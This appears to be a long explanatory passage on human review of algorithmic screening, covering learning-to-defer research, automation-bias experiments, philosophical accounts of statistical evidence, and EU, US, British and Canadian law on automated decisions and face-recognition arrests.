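In practice the agency wouldn't know how accurate its reviewers would be on her case, because they have never decided one like it. The system has to extrapolate here too. Suppose reviewers correctly judged 90% of past claimants with no missing records, 80% of those with one and 70% of those with two. A straight line through these figures predicts that they will correctly judge only 10% of people with eight. But a caseworker who has handled resettlement cases might find hers easy.

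More reviewer decisions won't necessarily fill the gap, because reviewers usually see only flagged people, which brings back the problem of selective labels. *Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (2022) notes that learning to defer offers no way to learn from such partial, non-random data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method based on conformal prediction that needs no training for deferral, but its calibration cases would still have to resemble the people it later screens.

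Some researchers are more hopeful. Montreuil's *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* presents the approach as an answer to AI systems' failures on out-of-distribution inputs. Humans may well be better at judging such inputs, but the system can benefit from their judgment only if it recognizes when an input is out-of-distribution, and the objective above doesn't require it to.

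### Learned deferral against uncertainty thresholds

A simpler system estimates the model's uncertainty and defers to a human when it exceeds a threshold, without predicting what the human will do. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) suspected that this approach would handle unfamiliar inputs better than learned deferral. They compared two learned methods with five uncertainty methods on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease. They used 70% of the images for training and 10% for testing.

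A good system defers the images it would get wrong, so its accuracy on the remaining images should rise as it defers more. The researchers averaged the model's accuracy on healthy eyes with its accuracy on diseased eyes, because a model that labeled every eye healthy would be right 97% of the time.

On familiar images, both learned methods improved at first and then got worse, one after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly diseased eyes, whether or not it would have judged them correctly. Both were also hard to adjust, because a slight change in the penalty for deferring could greatly change how many images they deferred. Three of the uncertainty methods improved steadily, but another, MC dropout, got worse the more it deferred.

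The researchers then blurred the test images or added noise. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, one learned method did worse at every deferral rate, which means it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. Only two uncertainty methods still worked as intended. The better one, SWAG, samples ten slightly different versions of a network and measures how much their outputs vary. It also detected the most glaucoma before any deferral, identifying 70.5% of diseased eyes, compared with 64.3% and 44.2% for the learned methods. The other method's uncertainty estimates were so small that choosing a threshold would be impractical.

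None of the seven models classified real photographs from a camera that was new to them well enough for a test of deferral to make sense. This is the study's closest parallel to an unfamiliar group of people, because the photographs were sound and only their source was new.

The comparison favours uncertainty thresholds, but it covers one disease and two learned methods. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* had reported steady gains from a learned method on other medical data. Wundram and Baumgartner also measured accuracy only on the images the models kept, so we don't know how well doctors would have judged the rest, and therefore how well the whole system would have worked.

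### The same comparison on records about people

Pearson's (2024) thesis on fraud detection, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, comes closer to screening. He used synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. A first model flagged about 29,000 applications, 12% of them fraudulent. He scrambled 20% of the flagged records in his test data and let each system pass 40% of cases to five simulated analysts. The table shows the average cost of mistakes per 100 cases.

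| How the system chose cases for analysts | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.70 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Learned deferral | 5.55 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| Unfamiliar records | 5.39 | 5.71 | 5.75 |
| Unfamiliar records first, then learned deferral | 5.18 | 5.25 | 4.83 |

The last method uses a novelty filter to send an analyst any record unlike both past frauds and past honest applications, then applies learned deferral to the rest. When noise was high, this method cost 18% less than learned deferral alone. Across a larger set of tests, learned deferral beat the simple unfamiliarity check about 94% of the time when noise was mild and analysts could take 40% or 50% of cases. The simple check did better about 78% of the time when noise was medium or high.

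An agency could copy this order of steps, but it shouldn't expect the same gains. Pearson's noisiest records had half their categories switched at random, which makes them easy to spot. A refugee's record is coherent, and the account holder of a savings club may not look unusual. The simulation also makes analysts more reliable than real ones. It generates their judgments by taking the right answer and sometimes reversing it, so it leaves out cases where analysts don't understand a person's history.

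### How much to review

Under Chow's rule, the system abstains when a score falls between two thresholds, and an agency can send those cases to a reviewer. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out where to put the thresholds when reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases. They assume that scores are calibrated and reviewers never err. Reviewing someone with score *p* then prevents min(*p*, 1 − *p*) mistakes on average. This is highest at 50%, so sending reviewers the cases closest to that score minimizes the expected number of mistakes.

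Real reviewers make mistakes. If they are wrong about a share *e* of cases, the expected gain from review drops to min(*p*, 1 − *p*) − *e*, which is negative for anyone the model already classifies more reliably than the reviewers do. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 claims. Of these, 8,000 score under 10% (3% on average), 1,000 score 10–30%, 500 score 30–70%, 300 score 70–90% and 200 score over 90% (95% on average). Scores are spread evenly within each of the three middle bands.

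| Scores sent to review | Cases reviewed | Mistakes if reviewers never err | Mistakes if reviewers err in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 710 | 710 |
| 30–70% | 500 | 510 | 560 |
| 10–90% | 1,800 | 250 | 430 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If reviewers never err, the first 500 reviews prevent an average of 0.4 mistakes each, and the next 1,300 prevent 0.2 each. With fallible reviewers, reviewing everyone is worse than reviewing no one. Having a human review every case can therefore be a bad policy, even without counting the staff it would take.

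The refugee's score would again put her among the last people to get a review. A novelty filter could give unfamiliar people a separate route to a reviewer, but the agency would have to set aside some of the review budget for it.

### Fraud analysts with limited time

Real decisions by fraud analysts are expensive to collect, so researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and partner universities simulated 50 analysts for *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023). Each simulated analyst could take only a limited number of cases. Some relied heavily on the model's score, some used only a few details of each application, and some were biased against applicants aged 50 or over.

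In the basic system, the model rejected the 5% of applications with the highest scores without review, so a newcomer with a very high score would never have reached an analyst. The next highest went to randomly chosen analysts until they had no time left, and the model accepted the rest. The table shows results for teams that could review half of all applications.

| Who decided | Total cost of mistakes | How many times as often honest applicants in the worse-off age group were rejected |
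|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 | 3.0 |
| With analysts who relied on the model's score | 814 | 2.6 |
| With analysts who used few details | 764 | 3.4 |
| With standard analysts | 731 | 3.2 |
| With analysts biased against older applicants | 712 | 5.0 |

Every team improved on the model, but the team that relied on the model's score improved on it least. The biased team had the lowest total cost, so a bank that looked only at cost would choose the analysts who treated older people worst. The study's weighting may contribute to this, because it counts one missed fraud as much as about 19 wrongful rejections.

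Alves and colleagues also trained a model to predict each analyst's mistakes and match cases to analysts. With a mixed team, this did slightly worse than random assignment, perhaps because the training data contained few frauds. It worked better when all the analysts had simple, predictable habits.

Their 2024 method, DeCCaF, learns from one analyst's decision per case, which is what real records usually provide, and then assigns a whole batch of cases at once. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right about the refugee and a 90% chance of being right about the local man, while Ben's chances are 60% and 85%. Ana is the better choice for both, but if each analyst has time for only one case, Ana should take the refugee. Together they would then make 1.8 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.5 if they swapped cases. In tests with nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes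 by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods, and was clearly better in five of six settings.

An agency that copied this would give its best reviewers the hardest cases, so their error rates would look worse than their colleagues'. Alves and colleagues suggest also giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, so that the agency can compare reviewers fairly.

Feedzai's *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* reports that its simulated analysts resemble real ones in how consistent they are and how often they agree. The dataset's latest version covers 30,000 cases. The paper also found that the ranking of deferral methods changes considerably with the analysts available, so an agency can't safely choose a method from someone else's results. Most public data wouldn't help an agency predict how its staff will react to the machine either. Kesgin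 (2026), in *HCCD-DS v2*, notes that most benchmarks record only what the model predicted, not whether the human accepted or overrode it, though his own replacement also uses simulated people.

### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when that rating was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 82% to 46%.

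Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for the same bias in government decisions in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, respectively.

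This is compatible with the radiology study, because the Dutch experiments compared the same advice from two sources, while the radiology study compared good advice with bad. People may follow bad advice from an algorithm because they follow bad advice from anyone who seems knowledgeable.

The second Dutch experiment also found that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this *selective adherence*. It could be worse for an unfamiliar person than general deference to machines. A reviewer who expects refugees to cheat would accept mistaken flags on refugees but carefully check those on everyone else.

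The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers' habits can change, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

In an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight reduces discrimination. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from one of two AI systems, one that discriminated by gender and one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either. Their oversight did not prevent the first system's discrimination, and their own biases still affected the results with the fair system. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead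 of fairness. A reviewer who sees one application at a time would also struggle to notice that a system treats women worse, since the pattern appears only across many cases.

Field evidence about reviewers is harder to interpret. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that Spanish police kept the risk level assigned by VioGén, a system that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have shown automation bias, or the system may usually have been right. To tell which, one would need to know what officers did when the system was wrong.

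### When reviewers do correct the machine

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about suspected child abuse and use a risk-scoring tool to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them which scores were faulty and overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval.

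Cheng and colleagues later studied the same tool's effect on Black and white children. Decisions based on the score alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between the two groups. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

A courtroom trial published in 2025 by Ben-Michael and colleagues also supports keeping a human in charge. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received algorithmic risk assessments in a randomly chosen share of cases. The assessments did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, but letting the algorithm decide alone would have made the decisions worse.

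These results are as solid as the laboratory ones, and they come from work that had real consequences. The Allegheny staff had an advantage that many reviewers lack. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the score didn't take into account, so a mistaken score could conflict with something they knew. The radiologists, by contrast, were rating the same picture as the machine.

### What "a human decides" requires

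A review protects an innocent person only if the reviewer's mistakes differ from the system's. In the first screening example, the system flags about 200 innocent travellers and about two threats in the unfamiliar group. If reviewers uphold both correct flags and clear 80% of the wrong ones, about 40 wrong flags remain. If the same unusual traits mislead both the system and the reviewers, and the reviewers clear only 20%, about 160 remain. Even in the better case, about 40 of the 42 upheld flags are wrong.

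More information helps a reviewer only if it is independent of the evidence the system used. In Angela Lipps's case, the Fargo detective only repeated the software's comparison of faces, whereas Lipps's bank records were independent evidence. For the refugee, having the reception centre confirm her addresses would help a reviewer more than a second look at a form with eight gaps.

Reviewers also have to understand the information they are given. A caseworker who has never heard of savings clubs will interpret the account holder's bank statement much as the model does. Practice alone may not be enough. In a 2015 study of face-search software by White and colleagues, people picking adults from the software's candidate lists made mistakes more than half the time. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, while specially trained examiners did better than both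 by 20 percentage points. People also tend to be worse at recognizing faces from ethnic groups they seldom see, so an untrained reviewer may have trouble with the same faces as the software.

All of this takes time. A caseworker who must finish 42 cases in a seven-hour day has ten minutes for each. An hour on the phone with an interpreter and a reception centre would take the time allotted to six cases. If managers count only finished cases, the quickest way to finish one is to uphold the flag, and the caseworker will rarely find out if that decision was wrong.

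Reviewers should probably make up their own minds before they see a score, or never see it, as is the case with requests for Universal Credit advances. But if an agency hides everything, reviewers won't learn when the model had hardly any data on people like the one they are reviewing, which might prompt them to look harder for outside evidence. The agency could pass on that warning without the threat score, but it would have to check that staff don't treat unfamiliar people as suspicious.

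Finally, reviewers need the power to overrule the system without being penalized for it. Allegheny's staff overrode wrong scores even though doing so took an extra step, but other reviewers may not, especially if they will be blamed for a missed fraud but not for a wrongful refusal.

An agency can test whether its reviewers are a safeguard by mixing closed cases with well-established outcomes into their ordinary work, including some that the model got wrong. The relevant measure is the share of wrong flags that reviewers clear, calculated separately for familiar and unfamiliar people. Their overall rate of agreement with the model would not show whether they catch its errors. If an agency has too few verified cases from a group to run this test, it doesn't yet know whether its reviewers protect that group.

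## What a match justifies in law and ethics

A reviewer who upholds a match still has to decide what it justifies doing to the person. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a high probability can be enough by itself, and courts and lawmakers have started to set limits for automated systems. The philosophers usually assume the probability is accurate, but it may be badly wrong for an out-of-distribution person. Such an error matters more to some of their arguments than to others.

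### The gatecrasher

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 did not. The organizers sue one spectator and have no evidence except these numbers. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court normally needs to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. The organizers should win by that standard. They could then sue everyone else on the same evidence and collect 1,000 admission fees, including 499 from people who had already paid.

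Most people think the organizers should lose. The narrow margin can't be the whole reason, because many would still object if 990 of the 1,000 had climbed the fence. Yet courts often rely on eyewitnesses, who are right much less than 99% of the time. The debate is about whether anything justifies treating statistical evidence differently from eyewitness testimony.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalizations. A court believes an eyewitness because people with good eyesight and no grudge usually report what they saw, which is also a claim about a group. If the court rejects a sound statistic and relies on the witness, it still generalizes, but with an error rate that nobody has measured. Schauer did not approve of using every accurate generalization, however. He thought there could be good reasons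 to leave ethnicity out of airport screening even if it had some predictive value, partly because officials tend to give it too much weight.

His defence covers only generalizations with a sound statistical basis. The resettled refugee's 99.6% fraud score has none, since no past claimant had a record like hers. The agency could answer that its formula works for claimants in general and that every rule misjudges somebody. That answer faces what philosophers call the *reference class problem*, which is that everyone belongs to many groups and the same evidence can mean different things in each. In the first screening example, a flag was much weaker evidence against members of the unfamiliar group than against people in general.

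Schauer accepted some crude rules, such as a fixed retirement age for pilots, because judging each pilot individually would bring mistakes of its own. This defence is reasonable when an agency can't easily tell whom its rule misjudges, but weak when an easy-to-run novelty filter would pick out the refugee's record.

### What caused the evidence

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the count of unpaid seats at the rodeo lacks the right causal link to the defendant. A witness who saw him climb the fence, by contrast, reports it because he climbed it.

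On this view, even a valid fraud probability of 99.6% would not be enough to hold the refugee liable, so more training data wouldn't help the agency. The agency would have to show that fraud caused the evidence against her, but war caused her missing records. A local claimant's payslips may be missing because he hid them, which is the kind of causal link Thomson wanted. The case of the convicted sex offenders also has this kind of link, because the trips to Dubai they declared didn't match the flights they booked.

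Face matches are harder to classify. The culprit's face produced the picture, so the suspect's presence at the scene explains the match if he is the culprit, but not if he is a lookalike. The police therefore can't tell which kind of evidence they have until they know who committed the crime.

Thomson's account also has a drawback. A court that preferred a witness who is right 70% of the time to a statistic that is right 95% of the time would make more mistakes, and some of those would harm innocent people.

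### If the person had been innocent

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence against someone is *sensitive* if it would probably not have existed had the person been innocent. Suppose 600 people at the rodeo didn't pay. If the defendant had paid, 599 would not have, and the organizers could have sued him on almost the same numbers. A witness, by contrast, would have had nothing to report. (Cohen's own figures are an odd exception. One more payment would have brought the probability down to exactly 50%, and the suit would have failed.)

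Enoch and his co-authors think courts should value sensitivity because of its connection to incentives, not for its own sake. If courts found spectators liable on statistical evidence alone, paying for a ticket would barely change anyone's chance of losing in court, so the law would give people little reason to pay.

This test suits screening well because a group's false positive rate roughly measures how sensitive a flag is for its members. By that measure, the flags in the same example were far less sensitive for the unfamiliar group than for everyone else. The measure is rough because it averages over people whose circumstances differ, and the same field can be sensitive for one claimant but not for another. The local claimant could produce his payslips if he had no hidden job. The refugee has no hidden job and still can't produce her papers, so the agency would flag her whether or not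 she cheated, and the flag gives her no reason to be honest.

A score can also be accurate without being sensitive to whether a particular claimant is honest. If nearly everyone with eight missing records committed fraud, 99.6% might be the right probability, but a rare honest claimant with eight missing records would get the same score.

### When a mistake would do more harm

Some philosophers hold that how much evidence we need to believe or accept something about a person depends on what is morally at stake, a view known as *moral encroachment*. One of their examples is the Black historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at a Washington club in 1995. A white woman took him for an attendant and asked him to fetch her coat. Few of the club's members were Black and many of its staff were, so a Black man there may have been more likely to be on the staff than a member.

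Rima Basu argues in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) that a racist belief about a person can itself wrong that person, even when statistics support it. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2018), gives more weight to the harm caused by errors, which builds up when many people make the same mistake about members of one group. For example, a bank, a landlord and a benefit office may all distrust a refugee because she is missing the same papers.

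Chow's rule for abstention contains a simple version of this idea. If the penalty for a wrong flag is 1,000 instead of 10, and the penalty for abstaining is still 1, the probability required to flag someone rises from 90% to 99.9%, and the refugee, at 99.6%, is no longer flagged. But if she had eleven missing records instead of eight, the same formula would put her just over 99.9% and the rule would flag her again, so a stricter threshold gives her little protection when the formula is wrong about her.

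Moral encroachment helps the refugee more if high stakes call for better evidence as well as a higher probability. Sarah Moss argued in 2018 that people often have a duty to keep in mind that someone might be an exception to a statistical pattern. A caseworker who did so would ask why the refugee's papers are missing. Critics reply that morality affects how we should act, not what the evidence supports. This objection makes little difference to an agency, which has to act either way.

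All these accounts give the refugee a defence, but they would diverge if the agency verified hundreds of similar cases and found that the score was right. Schauer could then accept the score as evidence against her, while Thomson would still want evidence linked to her own conduct. The accounts are also mostly about holding people liable, and a letter asking for one more document needs far less justification than that.

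### Air passengers and individual review

Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian non-profit association, challenged Belgium's law on air passenger data. In June 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, upheld the EU directive behind that law, but only on a narrow reading. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), automated matching produced so many false positives that the scheme's appropriateness "depends essentially" on staff properly checking each match by hand.

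The court also required national authorities to write criteria that target people whom officials could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, take account of evidence in a passenger's favour, and do not discriminate directly or indirectly. This could help the woman who broke her journey to collect an elderly aunt, because a reviewer should count the aunt's ticket for the rest of the trip in her favour.

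A flagged passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and software work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she goes to court, she and the judge must be able to examine the evidence and the criteria, although the state can withhold them from her when its security is at risk. These rights help only passengers who know they were flagged, and a passenger whom officers merely question for longer may never find out.

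The court barred self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. That wording doesn't clearly cover a model that developers train once, check and then leave unchanged. The court's reasoning may still apply to such a model. The court was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why an opaque program had produced a match, and a neural network that no longer learns can be just as opaque.

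### When a score is already a decision

Many agencies defend their software by saying that it only advises and that a human decides. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, used this defence after a bank refused a woman a loan. She complained about her score and wanted to know how SCHUFA had assessed her. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

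In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the organization receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because a bank using a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything.

This brought such scores under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR bars organizations from making fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorizes such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

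By the same reasoning, the rule may still apply to a benefit office whose caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a high score, even if a caseworker signs the letter. An office that hides scores from its staff, as Britain's does with benefit advances, has a better defence. Police work falls under a separate EU directive with a similar but more permissive rule. Britain replaced its version of the GDPR rule in 2025 and now generally allows automated decisions with safeguards, keeping the tighter limits mainly for sensitive data.

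In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which data were used in the assessment and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result could help.

For the refugee, such an explanation might be that her score would have been 82% instead of 99.6% if none of her records had been missing. She could then produce evidence about the war and the reception centre. But she would not learn from the explanation that the agency had never seen a claimant like her, which is the best reason to doubt both numbers.

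### An arrest based on a face match

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent check after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, reports that Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

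The detective, Ryan Kilmer, had a warrant, but Meredith saw "good reason" to think that no court would have issued it if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. For now, Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. According to the complaint, Kilmer's own department allowed face matches only as leads.

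Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case is at an early stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so nobody has yet established that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Other courts don't have to follow a district judge's ruling.

American courts haven't settled how to treat such warrants. In an Ohio case, a detective used face recognition to identify a suspect, and a trial judge excluded evidence from the search that followed. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* argued that the detective had concealed the use of face recognition from the court that issued the warrant. An appeals court reversed the exclusion in September 2025. That case concerned which evidence prosecutors could use, whereas Osorio wants damages.

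A low probability alone doesn't explain why an uncorroborated match is insufficient. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court allowed police to arrest all three men in a car containing cocaine when none of them would say whose it was. The court reasoned that any or all of them could have been involved. An arrest may therefore require less certainty than the 50.1% in L. Jonathan Cohen's rodeo hypothetical, where 501 of 1,000 spectators didn't pay but that statistic alone seems too weak to hold any one of them liable.

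Unlike a second look at the two faces, checking Osorio's whereabouts would have provided sensitive evidence in Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's sense, because the result would have depended on whether he had been at the bank. Requiring corroboration will therefore protect people only if courts insist on independent evidence, which was also missing in several of the earlier wrongful arrests.

### The EU AI Act

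The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems in the EU according to the risks they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the prediction of individual crime among nine banned practices. Most other screening tools in border control, policing and public benefits count as "high-risk", which means that agencies can use them under certain conditions. These provisions matter most to a flagged person:

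| Subject | Rule | Main exemption | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction | Nobody may predict that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Tools that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime | February 2025 |
| Human oversight | Overseers must have the training and authority to override the system | None specific to screening | December 2027 |
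| Face identification | Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Police, border and asylum authorities, if a law deems the check disproportionate | December 2027 |
| Police searches of recorded images | Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match | None | December 2027 |
| Explanation | A person can ask what role the system played in a decision and what the main reasons were | Cases where EU or national law restricts this right | Unclear |

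The dates for high-risk systems have been postponed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, attributes this to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonized standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month).

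It is unclear when the right to an explanation starts to apply. Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but this right covers decisions based on high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027. Systems already in use may have longer. Under the 2024 text, public authorities had until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, and the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, had until the end of 2030.

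The word "solely" narrows the ban on crime prediction. A police force that adds past arrests to a personal profile may avoid the ban, but its tool would then count as high-risk. The ban doesn't cover software that predicts only where crimes will happen, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

The two-person check has a similar gap. A law can exempt from it the authorities most likely to detain someone over a match. When the check applies, both people may just compare the same two photographs.

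The Act's high-risk rules mostly do not cover private fraud detection. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. If a bank freezes the refugee's account because of its fraud model, she may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

### Whether the system works for people like her

None of these rules gives a flagged person the right to have someone check, before an agency acts on the match, that the system was valid for people like them. The EU passenger ruling comes close, since it requires review criteria that let staff verify that the automated processing doesn't discriminate. But officers who review one match at a time will have difficulty verifying this.

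The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that is "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom agencies will use the system, and to report its performance for specific groups in the instructions where appropriate. Representative data may still contain very few unfamiliar people, and developers can't collect data on refugees from a war that hasn't started. A flagged person can complain to a regulator that a developer breached these duties, but she can't insist that anyone resolve the complaint before her case is decided.

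The 2026 amendments could make such checks easier. They allow more organizations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, including agencies that use high-risk systems developed by others. The European Union gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, which can in effect shut some groups out of public services. The permission applies only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. It removes a legal obstacle to measuring false positive rates by group, but an agency that doesn't want to know those rates can often choose not to measure them.

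British equality law requires more of public bodies. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident who had challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't relieve the force of its duty to check. Bridges did not have to prove the software was biased. The duty concerns groups that share a protected characteristic, such as race or age, so it may not help someone who is unfamiliar for another reason, such as belonging to a savings club.

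A Canadian case comes closest to requiring the check that an unfamiliar person needs. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that the prison service had assessed his risk with psychological and statistical tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous people. The service had known about this concern since 2000. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in *Ewert v. Canada* that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners was accurate. Ewert didn't have to prove that the tools had overstated his risk. The service had to find out whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and might have to stop using them if they did.

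Under such a rule, the agency would have to investigate whether its formula holds for refugees, and the refugee would not have to prove that the 99.6% figure is wrong. However, Ewert won under a prison statute, and the court rejected his constitutional claims. A lawyer in Europe could try a similar argument because the GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but it is unsettled whether a prediction about someone can legally count as inaccurate.

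## Choosing the next step after an uncertain match

An agency usually has to respond to a match before anyone has checked how well its system works for people like the one it flagged. The agency can start with a step that does little harm if the match is wrong, and go further only if the evidence gets stronger.

### From a letter to a cell

| Step | Example | What an innocent person loses | Can the agency undo it? |
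|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | A letter about a missing record | An hour or two | Nothing to undo |
| Verify | A call to a reception centre | Some privacy | Mostly |
| Delay | A held payment | Money for rent or food | Partly, by paying arrears |
| Search | A look through a suitcase or bank records | Privacy | No |
| Refuse | No benefit or no visa | The benefit or the journey | On appeal, if the person can wait |
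| Detain | A night in a cell | Liberty, perhaps a job | No, it can only pay compensation |

Suppose a step would do an innocent person harm *H* and prevent a loss *B* if the person is a fraudster. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the step does more good than harm when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the fraud would cost £500, a delay that does £50 of harm requires at least a 9% probability of fraud. A refusal that does £500 of harm requires 50%, and a detention that does £10,000 of harm requires 95%.

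The order of the steps isn't fixed, because a week without benefits can hurt a family more than a bag search hurts a traveller. The stakes also matter, which is one reason the law allows some arrests on much weaker evidence. A one-in-a-million chance of an attack that would do £1 billion of damage is an expected loss of £1,000, far more than it costs to X-ray a bag. That is a reason to X-ray everyone's bag, as airports do, rather than only the bags of unfamiliar people.

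### A second check with the same blind spot

Suppose 2% of claimants are fraudsters, and the system is 20 times as likely to flag a fraudster as a familiar innocent person. A match then raises the odds of fraud from 1:49 to 20:49, a probability of 29%. If the system is only twice as likely to flag a fraudster as an unfamiliar innocent person, a match raises the odds to 2:49, a probability of 3.9%.

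The agency now asks for documents from everyone it flagged. Four in five fraudsters fail this check, but only one in 20 innocent people do, so a failure multiplies the odds of fraud by 16. The table shows the results for 1,000 flagged people in each group. In the last column, 40% of the unfamiliar innocent people fail because they don't have the documents.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar, 5% of innocents fail | Unfamiliar, 40% of innocents fail |
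|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of fraud after the match | 29% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Fraudsters who fail the check | 232 | 31 | 31 |
| Innocent people who fail the check | 36 | 48 | 384 |
| Probability after a failure | 87% | 40% | 7.5% |
| Probability after a pass | 7.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

If the agency refused everyone who failed, it would turn away 36 honest people to stop 232 fraudsters in the first group, and 384 honest people to stop 31 fraudsters in the last.

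The resettled refugee belongs in the last column, because the missing papers that raised her fraud score also make her fail the document check. The agency would learn much more by calling her reception centre. If 80% of fraudsters and 5% of honest newcomers fail the reception-centre check, regardless of their documents, a failure would raise her probability of fraud from 7.5% to 57%, and a pass would lower it to 1.7%.

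### When a check is worth making

A further check is worth making if its result could change what the agency does, and if the harm from the mistakes it prevents would outweigh the burden of the check. The expected reduction in harm is the check's *value of information*.

Doctors use the same idea to decide whether to order a test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives the example of a feverish child in a country where malaria is common. Without a test, a doctor should treat the child, because malaria can kill and the treatment is fairly cheap. If a test is available, it makes sense to use it only if the result might change that decision. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out two limits on the probability of disease, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies to tuberculosis. The doctor rules the disease out below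 the lower limit, treats it above the upper limit, and tests in between.

For a benefit office, let *H* be the harm of refusing an honest person, *B* the loss from paying a fraudster and *K* the cost of the check. If a share *s* of fraudsters and a share *q* of innocent people fail it, the limits are

lower limit = (*K* + *qH*) / (*sB* + *qH*)

upper limit = ((1 − *q*)*H* − *K*) / ((1 − *s*)*B* + (1 − *q*)*H*).

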